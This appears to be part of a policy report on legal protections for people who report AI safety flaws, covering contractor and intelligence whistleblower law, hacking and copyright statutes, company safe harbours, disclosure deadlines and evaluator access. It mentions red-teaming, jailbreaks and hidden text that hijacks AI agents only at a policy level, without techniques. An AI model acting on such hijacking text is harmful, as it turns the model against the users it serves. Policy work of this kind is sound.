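Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on 20 November 2026, could make contractors more nervous about employees who talk to Congress. It requires contractors to tell the White House and their contracting agency "immediately" about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the government considers privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts.

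The order does not mention employees, and it cannot change the statutes that protect them. But National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) warns that managers may not know how to respond when they learn that an employee has been in touch with a committee. If an engineer writes to a senator and his staff reply with questions, her manager might treat the questions as a congressional request and send her name to the White House. A company could avoid this by telling managers that an employee's own letter is not the company's to report.

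The companies themselves have less protection. According to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" but said that whistleblower law does not protect a contractor that loses its contract for answering Congress. OpenAI may therefore have to consult the White House before answering questions from House Democrats that concern its government work.

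### Selling the government a product with security flaws

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers. It can apply to security flaws. In July 2025, Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with cybersecurity vulnerabilities between 2016 and 2023.

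The Justice Department alleged that Illumina knew it had not built adequate security into its products, gave its security staff too little support, failed to correct features that created weaknesses, and falsely told customers that its software met recognised security standards. Erica Lenore, a former director at the company, brought the lawsuit and received $1.9 million, about 19 percent of the settlement. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true, but the department maintained that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws.

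That position would help an AI engineer, who usually discovers a weakness before anyone has exploited it. If her company sold a chatbot to a federal agency and falsely promised that it had tested the filters, or that only a small team could reach the model, she could sue without waiting for an attack. She would have to show that the company knew the promise was false and that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. The law would not apply to a company that had poor security but had not lied about it, or to one that had sold the flawed product only to private customers.

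The False Claims Act also forbids retaliation. Since 2009 it has covered employees who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, even if they never planned to sue. In one of the first trials under the wider rule, a jury awarded more than $819,000 to a University of Virginia employee, according to The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026). The firm, which represented him, advises lawyers to combine claims under the Act with claims under the contractor statutes. The Act doubles back pay and lets employees go directly to court, but many judges require them to prove that they would have kept their jobs if they had not reported, which is harder than meeting the test under the contractor statutes.

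The False Claims Act is less useful for warning lawmakers. The lawsuit begins under a court seal, which keeps it secret while the Justice Department investigates, often for years. A whistleblower who tells a senator's office about the case during that time could be violating the seal, but she can generally still report the security flaw itself.

### How intelligence staff take secrets to Congress

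An intelligence officer cannot simply write to a senator about a classified programme. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence officers and contractors' employees a way to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. An urgent concern is a serious problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity involving classified information, lying to Congress about such an activity, or retaliation for reporting an urgent concern. It does not include differences of opinion about public policy.

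An intelligence agency employee who wants to bring a complaint to Congress first takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The inspector general then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions on how to contact them securely. In 2022 Congress told the inspectors general to appoint security officers who can give employees confidential advice on doing this.

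The best-known complaint under these rules shows how they can fail. On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent on the 26 August deadline. But the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it within the required seven days, because Justice Department lawyers advised that a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity. Atkinson told the committees about the complaint on 9 September, and they received it more than two weeks later, after a public dispute. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

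Retaliation is illegal in this sector too, including revoking a security clearance, which can end a career in intelligence. But the law leaves enforcement to the President, and employees have no right to sue. An employee who has exhausted the agency's own process can ask a panel of three inspectors general for a review, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that outsiders are generally in no position to judge decisions about clearances.

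The intelligence system handles secrets much better than the AI bill would, because it has trained recipients, secure rooms and short deadlines. An AI channel could copy these features without letting a company's chief executive delay a report, as Maguire delayed one. It would also need to give researchers the right to a jury trial that contractors have, because a secure channel is of little use to people who fear that using it will end their careers.

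Employees of federal contractors can already report flaws to inspectors general, who are on their list of approved recipients. An engineer could therefore give the technical details of a flaw to the Defense Department's inspector general and tell a senator only that the flaw exists, how long the company has known about it and who has the details.

### A government-run AI project

These rules would matter much more if the government took over the development of the most advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether it should, but proposes ways for the project's staff to raise the alarm. One is an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from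 nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposed channel would let both contractors and officials write the warnings.

For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent process like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal. This process would suit a technical prediction like Mikita Balesni's about models that nobody can monitor. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, though more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. She acknowledges the risk of sabotage. Still, a worker with that power would have less need to write to Congress.

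The staff's legal protection would depend largely on which agency ran the project. If the Energy Department ran it, the contractor statutes would generally apply, although they do not create a new right to disclose classified information. If the National Security Agency ran it, those statutes would not apply to anything contractors learned there. Staff would have to use the intelligence whistleblower route, and managers could argue that a complaint fell outside it because training a model is not an intelligence activity, or because a dispute over its safety is a difference of policy.

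People who use the dissent process would need their own protection. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' whistleblower complaints, has called it "untested" whether existing law covers people who use such channels. The project would probably employ both government employees and contractors, so Congress would have to amend the laws for each.

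## Researchers who do not work for the company they report on

Whistleblower statutes mostly protect people from whoever employs or pays them. Independent researchers and the staff of third-party evaluators often find security flaws in AI, but they have no such tie to the company they report on. Independent researchers test products already on sale, usually through an ordinary customer account. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that developers allow to examine their models, sometimes before release. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect independent researchers, and it would give evaluators' staff too little protection.

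### What an outsider can lose

If a company suspends an independent researcher's account, she cannot finish her study, check whether the company has fixed a flaw she found, or do any other work on that model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts over research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he showed that its product copied existing images.

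The paper also reports that researchers unsure of the rules told only a few close contacts about a flaw, or picked safer subjects to study. This evidence came from informal talks among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors acknowledged that it left out people whom the risk had deterred altogether.

Evaluators need access to unreleased models to do their work, and they can lose it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) shows how little say they have over that access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release, but got four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because they give it access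 to unreleased models and free use of their products.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluations would change this. No such requirement exists, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report to a senator can choose not to have that evaluator test its next model.

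### Computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and the computer's owner can sue. Longpre and colleagues feared that developers might use it against people who get a model to do things its makers did not intend, though they thought the legal analysis was complicated.

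Court rulings have made it harder for a company to win a lawsuit against a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher who asks a chatbot questions that its terms forbid is in a similar position if she pays for access to it. The justices left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. But the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had already said in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself.

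Power Ventures lost its case because it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a company has banned her is therefore at much greater legal risk than one who only broke the terms of service with her first account.

The Department of Justice reduced researchers' risk of prosecution in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make products safer. It also says that violating terms of service is not enough for a charge.

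Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out that the policy does not affect civil claims, so companies can still sue. The policy also may not cover every kind of AI testing. Getting a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice reveals a fault, but a prosecutor might not call it a security flaw. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws to businesses, made the same point in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some tests are crimes whatever the motive, such as making an image generator produce sexual pictures of children to prove that it can.

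### Copyright and terms of service

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office (Federal Register, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, 2024). In the latest round, researchers asked for an exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of AI, including through tests that bring out biased or sexually explicit material.

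The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024, but its reasoning helps researchers. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, found that their difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption* (2024) quotes an official as saying the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". If the research does not break section 1201, it needs no exemption, which is why the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A court could still disagree with the office, and the reasoning would not help someone who broke into a company's servers to copy a model.

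The Register thought that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem. Until they do, the main obstacle is developers' terms of service. Most forbid users to bypass a model's filters, so the tests most useful to a policymaker usually violate those terms.

A company that sues a researcher for breaking its terms of service has to show that the breach caused it a loss, and it may look as if it is trying to silence a critic. The social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published research on hate speech on the platform, alleging among other things that the group had broken X's terms of service. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Few academics could afford to defend such a case, even one they would win.

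Evaluators sign their own agreements, which usually include confidentiality clauses. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers them on the same terms as employees, so it does not protect an evaluator who can report a danger but no suspected violation of law.

### The call for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but the promises mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three companies. Midjourney was one of them, so an appeals process does not seem to be enough to keep researchers'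 accounts open.

The paper asked companies to make two commitments:

- A legal safe harbour. The company would not sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules, and would waive the terms of service that forbid the research.
- A technical safe harbour. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, would offer an independent review of research proposals, and would reinstate accounts it had suspended by mistake.

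Companies could reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that protection depend on what a person did, so anyone who caused harm or published a dangerous technique too early would lose it. That works for a promise not to sue, which matters only after the event. It works less well for a promise not to suspend accounts, because a company watching someone extract weapons instructions has to decide at once whether to cut them off. The paper therefore suggests that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for them. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's data.

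No company can grant immunity from prosecution, so the authors also asked governments for guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbours in law.

A larger group, including Longpre, Cohen and the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, widened the proposal in March 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They found that reporting of AI flaws was far less developed than reporting of software flaws, and proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes with safe harbours that cover many kinds of flaw, and a shared system for sending each report to every company the flaw affects. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief published a few weeks earlier, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for third-party researchers.

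### What companies promise now

OpenAI has gone further than most companies. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, it extended its safe harbour to research on model safety, and by November 2025 the rules of its reward programme included a promise of legal protection for "model issues research" that follows them. This protection can cover researchers who study jailbreaks, although the programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second programme that pays for some safety flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks a customer's AI agent at least half the time. It also excludes jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons, which researchers have to apply to join.

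Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, is narrower. It covers technical flaws in the company's websites and systems and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks but does not promise not to sue them. For flaws the policy covers, the company still decides "in our sole determination" whether someone acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues most wanted to remove this kind of condition.

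HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise in January 2026 that any of its customers can adopt for AI research. An adopter agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research, to relax its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The promise applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls. HackerOne named no adopters at launch. Its May 2026 record of an old Anthropic disclosure programme, which has since closed to new reports, shows HackerOne's general safe harbour for security research but not the AI promise. Anthropic may have adopted the AI promise for the programme that replaced it.

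### How software security handles a report

In ordinary software security, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that can fix it, on the understanding that she will publish after a set time, often 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. If the company ignores her, she can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the company and normally publishes 45 days after first trying to reach it. The flaw then gets a number in a public catalogue, so that everyone who uses the software can check whether it affects them.

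The deadline matters most, because it lets a person with no bargaining power put pressure on a large company without immediately revealing anything dangerous. AI developers have adopted private reporting but not a firm deadline. Under OpenAI's rules, researchers must keep the details confidential until the company authorises their release, which it "aims" to do within 90 days, and they have no right to publish if it misses that target. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written notice before publishing and sets no time limit, although it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

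OpenAI gives itself more freedom to publish flaws it finds in other companies' software than it gives outsiders who find flaws in its products. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* allows publication if the other company has not acted diligently or if publication is essential to the public interest. Outsiders would be much better off with the same rule.

AI flaws also lack a good coordinator. OpenAI does not issue catalogue numbers for jailbreaks, and Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several companies to report it to each one separately. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that Jonathan Spring, an AI official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, argued at an October 2024 workshop for handling AI flaws through the existing system for software flaws. That system would suit a badly protected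 server better than a jailbreak, because a developer often cannot remove a jailbreak's underlying weakness with one repair, and a 90-day deadline could expire while every product on the market was still exposed.

At the same workshop, Deb Raji, who had audited AI systems, said that one of the obstacles auditors face is a lack of protection against retaliation.

### Where a lawmaker fits

A report to a lawmaker fits this system badly. A senator cannot fix the flaw, and her office has no engineers to reproduce it and no secure way to share it with other companies. She can question the company in public or propose a law without knowing how to exploit the flaw.

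The companies' rules make no exception for reports to Congress or regulators. Anthropic's policy asks researchers not to disclose even "the existence of" a flaw to a third party without written notice. A researcher who told a senator about a flaw in its servers without that notice could therefore lose the company's promise not to sue. OpenAI's rule restricts only disclosure of the details, so a general warning might be allowed, although another rule tells researchers to use the reward programme's website for communication about flaws.

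Even if a researcher lost the protection of a safe harbour, the company would still need a valid claim to win a lawsuit against her. Few companies would want to explain to a judge why they were suing someone for writing to Congress, so they would be more likely to close her account. Adding a sentence to the safe harbour that lets researchers tell public officials about a flaw at any time, without technical details, would place almost no burden on a developer.

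Until then, a careful researcher would tell the company first, give it a deadline, and then send the lawmaker a letter that includes the dates but no instructions for exploiting the vulnerability. Shane Jones did something close to this when he wrote to Congress 52 days after reporting his findings to OpenAI.

A plan that AI policy researchers published in June 2024 would give outside researchers a better place to report dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. A company can't patch such an ability the way it patches a bug, and rivals may soon build models that have it too. So the plan would have Congress appoint a coordinator within the government to receive reports from developers, evaluators and independent researchers, and pass the important ones to agencies that could prepare. For example, if a tester found that an unreleased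 model could break into the software that runs power stations, officials could get that software repaired before the model was released.

The plan relied partly on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Experts interviewed for it also complained that nobody had defined dangerous capabilities precisely. Companies afraid of liability might flood the coordinator with trivial reports, while others might keep quiet because they were not sure the law protected them. The plan called for Congress to clarify the law for people reporting from outside government. Congress has not passed a law creating the coordinator.

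### The evaluator gap

Existing law gives evaluators' staff some protection, mostly from their own employers, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add to it. If a non-profit dismissed a tester for telling a senator that a developer's newest model was poorly secured, because it wanted to stay on good terms with the developer, the bill would cover her. The security lapse she reports need not be her employer's. This could matter at a firm like Accenture. NPR reports that its staff will have employee-like access at Anthropic while another part of the firm helps sell Anthropic's products.

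The bill does not protect the tester from the developer, though. If the non-profit supports her and the developer cuts off access for both of them, she has no claim, because she has never worked for the developer. She also cannot easily argue that she was its contractor, since many evaluations are unpaid partnerships.

Gitau and colleagues propose to fill this gap by protecting anyone to whom a company has granted access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, "under a written agreement". "Person" would include organisations, so the non-profit could bring a claim too. The definition of an employer would also cover any entity with contractual influence over the person's work for the developer. If the Labor Department's procedure did not suit such a case, the evaluator could go straight to federal court. Gitau and colleagues cite the law on federal contractors and the Supreme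 Court's decision in *Lawson* as precedents for basing protection on the work a person does, regardless of who employs them.

The amendment would be most useful against confidentiality agreements, because it would extend the bill's override of them to evaluators. An evaluator who saw a developer hide bad test results from a regulator could then report it without fear of being sued for breach of contract.

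The bill would do less about lost access. Its main remedies are reinstatement and double back pay, but the developer never paid the evaluator, so she would have no back pay to double. She could seek compensation for other losses, but a non-profit that receives no fee would struggle to prove them. The developer could also retaliate less obviously by letting a four-day agreement expire and choosing someone else next time. To address this, Congress would need to let judges order a developer to restore access, and to treat a refusal to renew as possible retaliation.

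### Would it make leaks more likely?

The amendment gives nobody new access to a developer's secrets, so a developer would be mistaken to object that it increases the number of people able to leak them. It would not protect messages to a competitor or posts online, and an evaluator who sold a model's design would be as liable as before. Many evaluators also see only a model's answers and cannot copy its weights.

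The objection is stronger if Congress also adopts another of Gitau and colleagues' proposals, to protect people who go to the press when official channels have failed. Staff at dozens of outside organisations, with varying security, could then decide that a regulator had been too slow and go public. That is another reason to protect public warnings only if they leave out the technical details.

The phrase "under a written agreement" may also cover more people than intended. Developers often let business customers who accept written terms try a model before its general release, so an employee of a bank testing a preview version might qualify. Congress could limit the protection to people given access in order to evaluate the system or the company's safety practices.

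A bigger danger is that developers would respond by giving fewer evaluators access. Deeper access makes evaluations more accurate, and developers now grant it voluntarily. If evaluators had a right to sue, a company might choose to have none, or hire a consulting firm with other business to lose. The amendment would therefore work best alongside a legal requirement for outside evaluation, such as the FRONTIER Act's proposed review by independent organisations, so that developers could not refuse access.
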